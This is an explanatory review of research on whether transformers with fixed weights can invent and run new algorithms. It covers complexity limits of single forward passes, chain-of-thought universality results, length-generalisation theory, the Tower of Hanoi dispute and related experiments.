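# Whether Transformers Can Invent New Algorithms at Inference Time

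## Background: what a new algorithm is and where a model could run one

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a stated kind. Long division is an algorithm, and so is any method that can sort every list of numbers. A transformer is the neural network design behind today's language models, which answer questions, write software and prove theorems. Developers train such a model on a very large amount of text and then usually leave it unchanged while people use it. Researchers disagree about whether a trained model, while it stays unchanged, can produce and carry out an algorithm that its training data did not contain, or whether it can only select and recombine what the data covered. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a good part of it is about what "new" means.

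### How a transformer produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols from a fixed vocabulary. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each token enters the first layer as a row of numbers, and every layer updates these rows in two steps. First, attention lets each position draw information from earlier positions, especially those whose contents match its query. Then a small network processes each position separately. The temporary values computed along the way are called activations. The stack outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run through the stack, called a forward pass, yields one next token. Software adds that token to the text and runs the stack again on the longer text.

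Training sets the weights, which are the numbers that determine what each layer does. The usual method takes a stretch of real text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and shifts all the weights slightly to make that token more likely. For example, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion weights and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens on about 140 billion tokens. The leading commercial models are far bigger. This stage produces a base model. More training usually follows, some of it reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts at a task and the weights are adjusted using rewards for the successful ones. Inference time is the period after training, when the model is in use and its weights stay fixed.

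Sorting fits this scheme easily. Einar Urdshals and Jasmina Urdshals, in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), write the task as a sequence such as 8, 3, 5, SEP, 3, 5, 8, where a separator divides the unsorted list from the answer. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers on such sequences, with 16 different numbers in each list. In the trained models, attention from the number just written falls mostly on the next larger number in the input, which then becomes the next token. This is a familiar procedure in programming, in which you write the smallest number and then repeatedly find the next larger one. Training on examples put it into the weights without anyone programming it.

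### Five degrees of novelty

The mildest kind of novelty is a new input. Gatmiry and colleagues drew fresh random lists throughout training, so their models almost never received the same list twice. The models still sorted them, which a lookup table could not do. But some of these models failed on scrambled runs of consecutive numbers, such as 41 to 56, which random sampling hardly ever produces. So a model can sort practically every list it is given without having the algorithm in the strict sense.

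A harder test is length generalisation, in which a model that trained on lists of 16 also sorts lists of, say, 100. This is possible because, as Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, one fixed set of weights defines a function on sequences of any length, at least if the model does not number its positions. In practice, models do not always achieve it. All of the sorting models that Gatmiry and colleagues compared had mastered lists of 16, but only some could sort longer ones. A test is out-of-distribution if it differs in a stated respect, such as length, from the training distribution (the kinds of examples the model trained on and how often each occurred).

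Combining known steps in a new way is a separate case. Suppose the training data contain examples of sorting lists in ascending order and of reversing lists, but none of sorting in descending order. A model that sorts a list in ascending order and then reverses it has combined two familiar steps in a new way.

A program's structure can also lie outside the support, which is the set of examples that have any chance of appearing in training, however rare. Suppose a model has seen thousands of sorting programs, all of which walk along the list and swap neighbours. Merge sort has a structure that none of them had, because it calls itself on each half of the list and then merges the results. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, tested transformers on unfamiliar programs using about seven million small arithmetic programs, for which they knew exactly what lay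 inside the support. The models had to write a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. They got 13.1% right at the first attempt whether the program's behaviour was familiar or unfamiliar. When the structure was unfamiliar, the rate fell from 18.8% to 13.0%, a relative drop of about 30%, so the task became harder but not impossible. (These rates are usually called pass@1, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.)

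The most novel algorithms rest on concepts absent from the training data. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights that they trained on English text from before 1931. Filing clerks of that time sorted cards, so the text includes the idea of ordering, but it has no digital computers or programming languages. The team put sample Python functions into the prompts of several such models and asked for new functions. This tests in-context learning, which means improving at a task from material in the prompt without changing the weights. Every correct answer was either a one-line program or a small edit of a sample. In the example they print, the model turned the encoder of a simple cipher into its decoder by changing a plus to a minus.

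People who argue about whether transformers can do something new often mean different things within this range. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) concerns a single missing entry in a rule whose other entries the model sees. Voigt and colleagues conclude that transformers struggle outside their training, but they mean whole program shapes, so their conclusion and Gray's can both be right.

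Whether an algorithm is new to the world is a separate question from all five. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) presents AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that found a way to sort three numbers in 17 processor instructions, where the best human routine took 18. AlphaDev's short sorting routines are now part of a standard C++ library. The 17-instruction routine saves an instruction because an earlier comparison makes part of a later one unnecessary. Nobody had written it before, but by the measure above it is a new combination of known steps. A model that came up with merge sort after training on data with no programs that call themselves would add nothing new to computer science, but it would have done something much more surprising.

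### Four places where a procedure can live

A procedure can run entirely in the activations of one forward pass, but the fixed number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another, and some inputs may need more. The small sorting models do only one step per pass, finding the next number. They repeat this step because each number they output becomes input to the next pass. Zhou and colleagues describe this as an outer loop around the network.

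The model can also write out steps that are not part of the answer and read them back, which is a chain of thought. For merge sort it might write the two halves, then each half in order, then the merged list. On paper there is no limit to what this allows. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, proved that a model with fixed weights that keeps rereading its own output can run any algorithm whatever, provided it has the right prompt and unlimited room to write. So the open matter is whether a model can find an algorithm that it lacks, since running one is possible in principle. (Steven Byrnes, in the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, calls this sort of universality trivial and holds that real understanding has to sit in the weights.)

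The third place a model could run an algorithm is in code. The model writes a sorting function, an ordinary computer runs it on test lists, and the outputs or error messages come back as further tokens. A model that works in such a loop with tools is called an agent. It doesn't have to do the sorting itself, and a failed test can expose a mistake that the model would have missed on rereading. People can disagree about whether the resulting algorithm belongs to the model or to the model together with its interpreter, but the model's weights stay the same in either case.

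A model's weights do change when it learns a procedure through more training, such as further reinforcement learning or test-time training, which briefly updates the weights on the task at hand before the model answers. AlphaDev is one example, because its network kept learning from the search. Another is the system used in *A New Gap Sequence for Shellsort* (Liu, 2026) to improve Shellsort, an old sorting method that first orders elements far apart and then elements progressively closer together. A transformer with about 1.1 million weights proposed changes to programs that choose the distances, a computer ran each program and counted its operations, and the counts were used to train the transformer further. On large lists, the final sequence of distances needed slightly fewer operations than the best earlier ones (under 0.1% fewer than the two closest). This is a discovery, but it is not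 direct evidence about a model whose weights are fixed. Only activations, written reasoning and executed code count as inference time with fixed weights.

### The two claims, and what would count against them

Some researchers hold that language models only interpolate, predicting a new case from its similarity to training cases. In the strongest version of this view, everything a fixed model writes is a blend of similar training material, and large models seem inventive because they have seen so much data that it nearly always includes something similar. Voigt and colleagues come close to this view when they write, "What appears to be zero-shot algorithmic reasoning is often just dense manifold interpolation." (Zero-shot means without worked examples in the prompt.) In their experiments, the out-of-distribution problems that the models solved were closer to the training examples than the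 ones they failed. François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC puzzles, makes a related distinction between local generalisation and anything broader. If the claim is true, a model needs representative data, that is, training examples that cover the cases in which people later want the behaviour. For example, a model could write merge sort only if its training data included merge sort or a closely related algorithm.

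The other camp holds that training on enough varied material leaves a model with general operations as well as stored examples. The model learns to compare, copy, repeat and check a result against a requirement, and gains some skill at combining these operations. In this camp's view, a model with fixed weights can then take only a statement of the problem and build a working procedure that does not closely resemble any in its training data. One clear case would be enough to show this, even if such cases were rare.

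A clean test of whether transformers can only interpolate is a problem where the most similar examples suggest the wrong answer. Gray built one from XOR, a rule whose output is 1 when an odd number of its input bits are 1. Changing any single bit flips the output, so if a researcher withholds the answer for one input pattern, the patterns most like it all have the opposite answer. Gray proves that several standard similarity-based methods must get the withheld answer wrong. Small transformers recovered the right answer in some runs, but they did so during training, from the errors that a wrong guess caused in later predictions. The result therefore refutes the idea that transformers as such can only interpolate, but it doesn't show whether they can invent algorithms at inference time. Comparable evidence for that would be a correct, tested algorithm produced by a model with fixed weights,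 with nothing close to the algorithm in the model's complete training data.

However, "close" has to be defined before the test. Gray concedes that one can always devise a description of the data under which the missing case resembles the others, though this requires knowing the answer. If any shared building block counts as similarity, no result could count against the interpolation claim.

No single failure refutes the constructive claim, so evidence against it has to be a pattern of failures. A telling pattern would be that models cannot find an algorithm, despite having the ingredients, time and tools, but can carry it out once someone describes it. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) found roughly this in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They suppressed three models' knowledge of 20 famous algorithms, then gave them tasks that called for those algorithms and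 a Python interpreter to run and test code. Nine of the algorithms were never recovered by any model without hints. With step-by-step descriptions, two of the three models succeeded at least sometimes on each of these nine, which suggests that the difficulty was mostly in finding the algorithms. The models had 4 to 12 billion weights, which is small for 2026, and larger ones may well do better.

### Why large models are hard to test

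Clean evidence is hardest to get for the most capable models. Their developers mostly keep the training data secret, and even published datasets contain far more text than anyone can read. When such a model writes an unusual sorting routine, outsiders cannot check whether its training data included a similar one.

Benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems, have the same problem, called contamination, when the test problems or equivalents of them appear in the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that were worded differently from a test problem but whose solution would also solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set from the programming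 contest site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than about 6.5% of these matches, since the filters mostly look for shared strings of text. Their definition is generous (a training item that poses a more general task also counts), and complete overlap is not that surprising for beginners' exercises. But when they trained models on reworded versions of some problems from a set of reasoning puzzles, at about the rate they estimated for real training data, scores on the other puzzles in the set rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. A good score can thus reflect familiarity with a type of problem, even when the exact problem is new.

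Researchers get around this in several ways, each with a drawback. Gatmiry and colleagues, Gray, and Voigt and colleagues train small models on data they generate themselves, so they know exactly what the training data contains. But a two-layer network trained only on lists of numbers lacks the broad range of skills that the constructive claim relies on.

Other researchers withhold material from larger models. Retraining a modern model without any trace of, say, Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues suppressed the knowledge after training, which does not guarantee its removal. Historical models are instead trained on older text, but later text gets in through wrong dates, library stamps and modern footnotes. The pre-1931 model of Levine and colleagues, for example, contains some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. To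 guard against such leaks, Luo and colleagues built a new token vocabulary from the old texts alone.

Testing a model on previously unsolved problems ensures that it didn't see the answers in training, because no text could contain them. It remains unclear how close a solution was to ideas already in the training text, and how much a surrounding search program or further training contributed.

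## What a transformer with fixed weights can compute

A model can invent and use an algorithm only if it has the means to run it. A single forward pass tightly limits what a model can run because the number of layers is fixed. A longer prompt gets more total computation, since each layer processes all positions at once, but a model with 80 layers still updates its activations only 80 times, however long the prompt is.

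### The limit of a single pass

Complexity theorists study this kind of wide, shallow computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a MAJORITY gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its input. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when the number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. It includes substantial problems, such as adding long lists of numbers and multiplying or dividing long numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from their earlier proof that a transformer that answers immediately after reading its input can solve only problems in TC0. The proof covers every possible setting of the weights, so training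 cannot remove this limit.

Finding the final order of five cups after a list of shuffles is probably outside TC0. If the cups start as A B C D E, "swap the first two" gives B A C D E, "move the first cup to the end" then gives A C D E B, and "swap the last two" gives A C D B E. The order of the shuffles matters, so you can't find the answer by counting how often each one occurs. You can save some time by combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, in parallel, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand shuffles take about ten rounds this way, and a million take about twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, while a transformer's number of layers is fixed.

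Barrington showed in 1986 that a method for tracking five shuffled objects in a fixed number of rounds would give one for every problem in NC1, a class in which the circuit's depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Complexity theorists widely believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, but nobody had proved it when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote, so the limit on cup shuffling depends on that conjecture. If similar conjectures hold, a single pass also cannot do other familiar tasks, such as deciding whether you can get from one point to another in a network of one-way streets, or solving systems of linear equations.

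The limit concerns inputs that grow without end. A model with dozens of layers may well handle twenty shuffles in one pass, and nothing in the theory forbids it. (Some critics also use fixed depth as an argument against learning from context, which is a separate matter.)

The result also depends on how precisely the network stores its numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of digits grow with the logarithm of the text's length, just enough to tell all the positions apart. Real hardware uses a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that under these conditions a single pass can solve only problems in AC0, which is TC0 without the MAJORITY gates, so it cannot tell whether a sufficiently long string contains an odd number of 1s.

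### Why writing steps down lifts the limit

Suppose a model has worked out the arrangement of the cups after some shuffles, and the result is in the activations of layer 50. Only the layers above can use it. If the model writes the arrangement down as tokens, the next forward pass reads them at layer 1, so every layer can use them. Each pass then needs to apply only one shuffle to the last written arrangement, which is easy. The model can track a thousand shuffles by writing about a thousand arrangements, and it needs no more layers than it does for ten shuffles.

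The tokens a model writes before its answer have to contain the intermediate result. Li and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Wei and others, in which a model first wrote a row of dots as long as the working the problem required. It did no better than when it answered directly. The dots gave it extra forward passes but no partial result to continue from.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the five-object task in three ways. Some models learned from the final answers alone. A second group also received the running arrangements as training labels but could not write them down and read them back. A third group learned to write them out. Without written steps, accuracy at naming an object's final place was mostly around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five places. Only the models that wrote out the steps did the task well. The second group had the same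 information about intermediate results during training as the third, so that information alone doesn't explain the advantage of writing out the steps. On addition modulo 7, where order makes no difference, shallow models handled moderately long inputs without written steps.

How much a model gains depends on how many steps it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer with a tape for memory, by writing t tokens. An ordinary computer can also imitate the transformer's passes without much extra time. If the number of written steps is bounded by some power of the input's length, a transformer can therefore solve exactly the problems in P, the class that theorists treat as efficiently solvable. Li and colleagues likewise proved that a transformer can evaluate any circuit of T gates by writing T steps,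 using one token per gate. Attention fetches the values of the gate's inputs from earlier tokens, the layer's small network computes the gate's output, and the model writes that output as the next token.

| Written steps for an input of length n | Merrill and Sabharwal: precision grows with log n | Li and colleagues: fixed precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Only problems in AC0 |
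| About log n | Only problems solvable with very little memory (class L) | Still only AC0 |
| About n | Every machine with a fixed number of states, including the cup shuffles | Every circuit of about n gates, including the cup shuffles |
| Up to some power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Exactly the problems with circuits of that size (P/poly) |

A few written steps therefore add little, and the clear gain starts when the written steps are about as long as the input. Both theorems idealise the network. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs small changes to the usual layer design and attention that spreads evenly over the best-matching positions and ignores all others. Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length and store the circuit's wiring in the signals that mark each token's position, which comes close to building the algorithm into the network in advance.

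### One set of weights for every algorithm

People use the same model for thousands of tasks by changing only the prompt. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that a single transformer of fixed size can compute every computable function, if it gets the right prompt for that function and can write as many steps as it needs. Each prompt is finite but works for inputs of any length, so it can't be a list of answers. The weights can't store all the functions either, because there are infinitely many.

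In their construction, the prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. The machine can halt, move left or right on a tape, write a 0 or a 1, and jump to another instruction depending on the symbol it is reading. A program that flips one bit takes five instructions: jump to the fourth if the cell holds 1; write 1; halt; write 0; halt. The transformer executes the program by writing down each step, and it reconstructs the state of the tapes from this record. This is fairly efficient, since a computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine needs at most on the order of t log t written tokens. Like most proofs of this kind, this one assumes that the network's arithmetic is exact.

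Qiu and colleagues chose the weights in this theorem by hand so that the proof would work, and they do not show that training on text or anything else would produce them. As with Lewandowski and colleagues' universality result, someone also has to supply the right prompt. If the algorithm is new, the person who writes that prompt has invented it, and the transformer only runs it.

The theorem does rule out the objection that fixed weights by themselves make invention impossible. A procedure that goes through all short programs in turn and tests each one against a checkable requirement is computable, so Qiu and colleagues' transformer could run it and would eventually find merge sort without anyone having described it. That search would take absurdly long, so the dispute has to be about what trained models can do in a realistic amount of time.

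### Training a transformer to run programs

*Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether training can find weights that act as a general computer. It introduces MicroPy, a small programming language with procedures, conditions, recursion (procedures that call themselves) and stored values that a program can change. MicroPy can in principle express any computation, but it has no built-in arithmetic, so even adding two numbers takes a program that works through their bits.

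A transformer with ten layers and 59.5 million weights was trained to execute this language one small step at a time. The training programs were random and did nothing meaningful. Each training example was a single step that either looked something up, such as the definition of a procedure or the value of a variable, or simplified an expression.

Take the expression foo(bar(obj1)), where foo and bar are both procedures that simply return whatever they receive. The prompt contains their definitions. Roughly, the evaluation goes like this:

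1. The model looks up the expression and finds that it must apply foo to the result of something else.
2. It opens a sub-task for that inner part and finds bar applied to obj1. Since obj1 is a constant, it stands for itself.
3. It looks up the definition of bar and opens a workspace with the note that x is obj1.
4. The body of bar asks for the value of x. The model reads the note and writes obj1.
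5. The workspace closes, and only obj1 remains, now as the input to foo.
6. The same moves for foo give the final answer, obj1.

Closing a workspace relies on a method called PENCIL (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025). In an ordinary chain of thought everything stays in the text, so a computation of a million steps needs at least a million tokens. With PENCIL the model also learns to write three markers: one to open a piece of work, one to separate the working from its result, and one to close it. When the model writes the closing marker, a simple program outside the model deletes the working and the markers, leaving only the result. Pieces of work can be nested, like procedure calls in ordinary software. The text then only has to be as long as the memory the computation needs at any one moment, however long the computation runs.

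Yang and colleagues tried this on SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that satisfy a list of conditions. With ten variables, deleting finished work cut the longest text from 13,804 tokens to 2,507. Small transformers trained with PENCIL always decided correctly whether a problem had a solution, while those trained with an ordinary chain of thought were right half the time, no better than guessing. A model with 25 million weights also solved 97% of instances of Einstein's puzzle, where you work out from clues who lives in which house. In all these cases the training data included the steps of the solving procedure, so the models learned to carry out a known method.

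Xu and colleagues tested their MicroPy model on 252 human-written programs. These copied and flipped bit strings, added and multiplied binary numbers of up to ten bits, and checked or solved SAT problems with two to four variables. The model got every token right over about 225,000 steps. The longest multiplication took 7,552 steps, while training programs had run for at most 128. However, the model's context never exceeded 4,096 tokens, so it was handling many more inputs in a row than in training, but not longer ones.

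This is good evidence that training can produce a general interpreter, at least for a small language and within a limited memory. But the result depends heavily on what the training data covers. Xu and colleagues describe two failures in models trained on a less varied mix of examples. In one, the model had to copy a list of 52 stored values, longer than any it had seen in training. It replaced one object's name with another plausible name, then continued correctly for about 200 tokens. The correct name was in the prompt but was not among the model's ten most likely choices. The other failure involved procedures that take no inputs, which were missing from the less varied data. The model made only seven wrong predictions in 3,544 steps, all where such procedures were called, but that was enough to ruin the program. Both problems disappeared once the training data included the missing cases.

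This result gives both sides some support. Taken as a whole, the test programs were almost entirely new, and the model ran them perfectly, which memorizing similar programs would not explain. Yet the designers had made sure that training covered each kind of step in those programs, and the model made mistakes where they hadn't. The result also comes from a single training run, and the designers knew in advance which kinds of step their language would need, whereas nobody has such a list for inventing an algorithm.

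### Running an algorithm and inventing one

In the MicroPy experiment, people wrote the algorithms and the model ran them. Finding an algorithm and carrying it out are different abilities, and a system can have either without the other. For instance, Zhao and colleagues' small models could sometimes carry out an algorithm from a description when they had failed to find it themselves. A model can also have an algorithm but fail to carry it out by hand, just as most people would make a mistake when multiplying two 40-digit numbers.

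The best-known dispute about this began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple. It tested models on puzzles including the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. You move one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. The models had to list every move. Reasoning models of early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did well with few disks and began to fail at about seven or eight. With a few more disks, they never succeeded.

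Then the researchers put the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, but performance still collapsed at about the same point. Shojaee and colleagues found this striking because working out a method should take much more computation than executing one, and they concluded that the models were weak at following logical steps. Supplying the algorithm didn't help on a less familiar puzzle with jumping checkers either. They ran this second test to answer the objection that the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise, so the models already knew the algorithm and gained nothing from seeing it again.

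In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. Some models had stopped partway, with a note about avoiding an overly long answer. Lawsen also noticed that some instances of another puzzle, about crossing a river, had no solution, and Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those instances. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right, though there were few trials.

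Several findings weaken the argument about output limits. Lawsen estimated that the permitted length had room for 12 or 13 disks, well beyond the point of collapse, and so suggested that the models were giving up early. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the models typically made their first illegal move around move 40 of 255, which is an error rather than an early stop. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), a retest with Claude and DeepSeek models, also found that the token limit was not the main constraint. The program test is better evidence, but it shows only that the models had the algorithm in a usable form. It does not show that they could have invented it, since solutions to this puzzle are all over the internet.

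A better explanation of the collapse is that small errors pile up. If a model gets each token right with a probability of 99.99%, it has less than a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, worked out a more realistic version. They assume that the model runs the right procedure with slightly wrong weights, so that each step pays a little attention to tokens it should ignore. These deviations add up along the text, and a wrong token appears when their total size crosses a threshold. If the largest deviation has q independent components, each varying like a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to the task's length c, the chance of a fully correct answer is

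accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where r measures the noise per token, Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. On a graph, accuracy stays near 100% for short tasks and then drops away.

They compared this curve with about 200,000 answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight tasks. For the Tower of Hanoi, they relabelled the disks at random so that a memorised solution would not work, and supplied a rule for finding which disk to move from the binary form of the move's number. Accuracy still collapsed along the predicted curve. This is not proof, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many falling curves. The one clear exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the formula failed completely but fitted again once the prompt forced the model to follow one specific method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that, without that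 instruction, the model uses different methods for different lengths.

If accumulated noise is the problem, shorter and cleaner contexts should help, and they do. *LEAD* (2026) describes a setup in which the model receives the strategy and the current position, writes one move and the resulting position, and then starts again without the history. This removes the errors that build up through the context, much as PENCIL does by deleting finished work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system of language models solved a twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The models tested by Shojaee and colleagues, Lawsen, and Raju and Netrapalli all date from 2025, so their breaking points are weak evidence of where the leading models of late 2026 would fail.

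## Which algorithms training tends to find

A transformer may never learn an algorithm that it is able to run. Training moves the weights towards settings that fit the examples, but a huge number of settings fit any given set of examples, and they can give different answers on other inputs. A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to arrive at some of these settings rather than others. Part of this bias comes from the architecture, which makes some procedures easier than others to build from a few layers. The rest comes from the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the weights.

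Counting is a simple task where a model can learn a shortcut instead of the true algorithm. Zhou and colleagues gave small transformers two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and trained them to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and then stop. The true algorithm adds one each time and stops at the second number. But if every training example contains ten numbers, the rule "stop after ten numbers" fits the data just as well. Models trained on only one length did not generalise to others. Models trained on lengths from 1 to 60 counted almost perfectly at lengths up to 150.

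The bias can also favour the more general rule. In another of their experiments, a transformer learned to report whether all 20 bits in a row were 1. The last five bits were always 1 in training, so a rule that checks only the first 15 would fit the training data equally well. The model was still right every time on rows with a 0 among the last five. Zhou and colleagues explain that a single attention step can search the whole row for a 0, whereas ignoring the last five positions requires extra mechanisms. Simple networks without attention did not behave this way.

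It is harder to tell how much of the bias comes from the optimiser. If you drew weights at random until some setting fit all the examples, you would usually get a simple rule, because a large network can implement a simple rule in many equivalent ways. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, use this procedure as an admittedly imperfect stand-in for real training. In their experiments with ordinary training, more complex rules needed more data, while network size made relatively little difference.

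### Predicting success on longer inputs

Researchers mostly study this bias through length generalisation, since shortcuts that work at the training lengths tend to fail on longer inputs. To predict where that happens, Zhou and colleagues used RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror the transformer's. A line of a RASP program can change every token separately or, as attention does, collect information from earlier tokens that meet a condition. RASP has no loops. In their restricted version, RASP-L, a program can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but it can't, for example, halve a position to find the middle of the text.

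The RASP-L conjecture is that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them.

A short program can copy a sequence in which no symbol repeats by finding the current symbol in the input and writing the one that follows it. Copying a sequence made of only two symbols has no such program, because each symbol occurs many times and the model has to track its exact place. Models trained to copy up to 40 distinct symbols copied 50 perfectly, but models failed on two-symbol sequences longer than those in training. Parity (whether the number of 1s is odd) and ordinary addition also lack simple programs, and on these tasks the models did no better than chance on inputs five tokens longer than the training inputs.

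Zhou and colleagues then used the conjecture to repair some of the failures. For parity, they labelled each bit with a letter and had the model write the running answer after every 1. This version has a short RASP-L program, and every model trained on up to 40 bits solved 50-bit inputs. For addition, they labelled the matching digits and had the model write the sum backwards, so that each carry depends on the digit it has just written. For finding the most frequent symbol, however, they designed a scratchpad (a format for written working) that looks natural to people but has no short RASP-L program, and the models did worse with it.

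The conjecture can't be used to predict how varied the data must be, because there is no general way to find the shortest program that fits a dataset. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe and colleagues (2024) doubt that a short program is always easy to learn, because they expect large networks to start out mixing many computations chaotically.

### A theory based on counting

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the conjecture for idealised training. It uses a variant of C-RASP, a language whose programs count the earlier positions that satisfy a condition, add or subtract these counts, and compare them. Checking whether a string has more a's than b's takes two counts and one comparison, so the theory predicts that transformers trained on short strings will succeed on longer ones. The paper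 also proves that no program in this variant can compute parity, which depends on whether a count is odd.

The learner in the theorem is given every input up to half its maximum length and picks something very close to the simplest transformer that fits them all. Only finitely many algorithms are simple enough to be candidates. Each wrong candidate gives a wrong output at some length, so once the training inputs are long enough, only correct ones remain.

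Training results largely matched the prediction. For 17 simple formal languages, Huang and colleagues found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols succeeded on strings of 101 to 150 symbols for the 13 languages but failed for the other four. One of those four looks trivial, since it only requires deciding whether the last symbol other than e in a string of a, b and e is a b. All these tasks lie in TC0, so the limit on a single pass does not explain the pattern. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses the same theory to explain the occasional mistakes that transformers keep making on a related memory task.

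Position encodings, which mark where each token stands, affect these results in two ways. If a model learns a separate encoding for each position, the encodings for positions that never occur in training stay untrained. Huang and colleagues avoided this by starting each training example at a random position. Encodings also change which programs are available. For example, a model can tell whether a string of a's has even length by looking only at the last position if its encodings alternate between odd and even positions, but C-RASP has no program for this task without positional information. Models without encodings still generalised on tasks whose programs need no positions, such as comparing the numbers of a's and b's.

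### How long the training examples must be

The theorem doesn't specify what training length is sufficient. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no general method can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the C-RASP program, even for programs with only two nested levels of counting. Their proof treats the number of times each letter occurs in a string as a whole number, and a C-RASP program can check whether these numbers solve a given equation. This program gives the same answers as one that rejects every string, until the first string that encodes a solution. A method for calculating a sufficient length would therefore make it possible to decide whether the equation has a solution, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for all such equations.

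At the fixed numerical precision of real hardware, a computable bound does exist, but it is exponential in the size of the program, and the same paper proves that the worst cases need strings that long. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) shows that many of the necessary strings are repetitive and that their length grows only polynomially after compression, although the number of training examples required is still exponential.

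Henry and colleagues add the number of examples to the calculation. One task is to decide whether a string contains every letter of a 15-letter alphabet. No string shorter than 15 letters can, so "always answer no" fits any number of examples that short. About three in a million random strings of exactly 15 letters contain every letter, compared with more than 90% of strings of 75 letters. Using somewhat longer examples can therefore exponentially reduce the number needed, at least until most examples already show the whole rule. In experiments that tested models on strings five times as long as those in training, training on longer examples often worked better than training on more short ones with the same total number of tokens.

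This fits an older result that Yang, Bergsträßer and their co-authors recall. In 2021, Nogueira and others found that models with 50 million to 3 billion weights could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15 digits, whereas training on 30 digits carried over to 60 digits. Larger models did not make up for the lengths missing from training. Henry and colleagues' bounds have constants too large to give usable numbers for a real model, so only the shape of the trade-off is useful.

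### Composition, comparison and where facts are stored

A rule can also fail to carry over for reasons other than length. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, tested whether transformers can apply a learned rule to facts they have never used it on. They invented a world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The models learned all the single facts and many two-step facts, which combine two single ones. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together give "Barack's wife was born in 1964". However, 5% of the single facts were never used in any two-step example.

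After about 14,000 steps, the models fitted the training data but answered at most 9.2% of new two-step questions about the ordinary facts correctly. After roughly 50 times as much training, they answered nearly all of them correctly. Researchers call this grokking, a jump in accuracy long after a model has memorised its training data. On two-step questions about the withheld facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after two million steps.

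A second task was comparison, such as deciding which of two people is older. The models again improved only after very long training, but this time the rule also worked for people whose ages they had learned but whom they had never seen in a comparison.

Wang and colleagues traced the difference to which layers look up the facts. In the composition task, the lower layers look up that Barack's wife is Michelle, and the upper layers then look up when Michelle was born. The upper layers therefore need their own copy of the second fact. Training creates such copies only for facts that serve as second steps in the examples, so the withheld facts are missing from the upper layers. In the comparison task, the model looks up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, where every individual fact is available.

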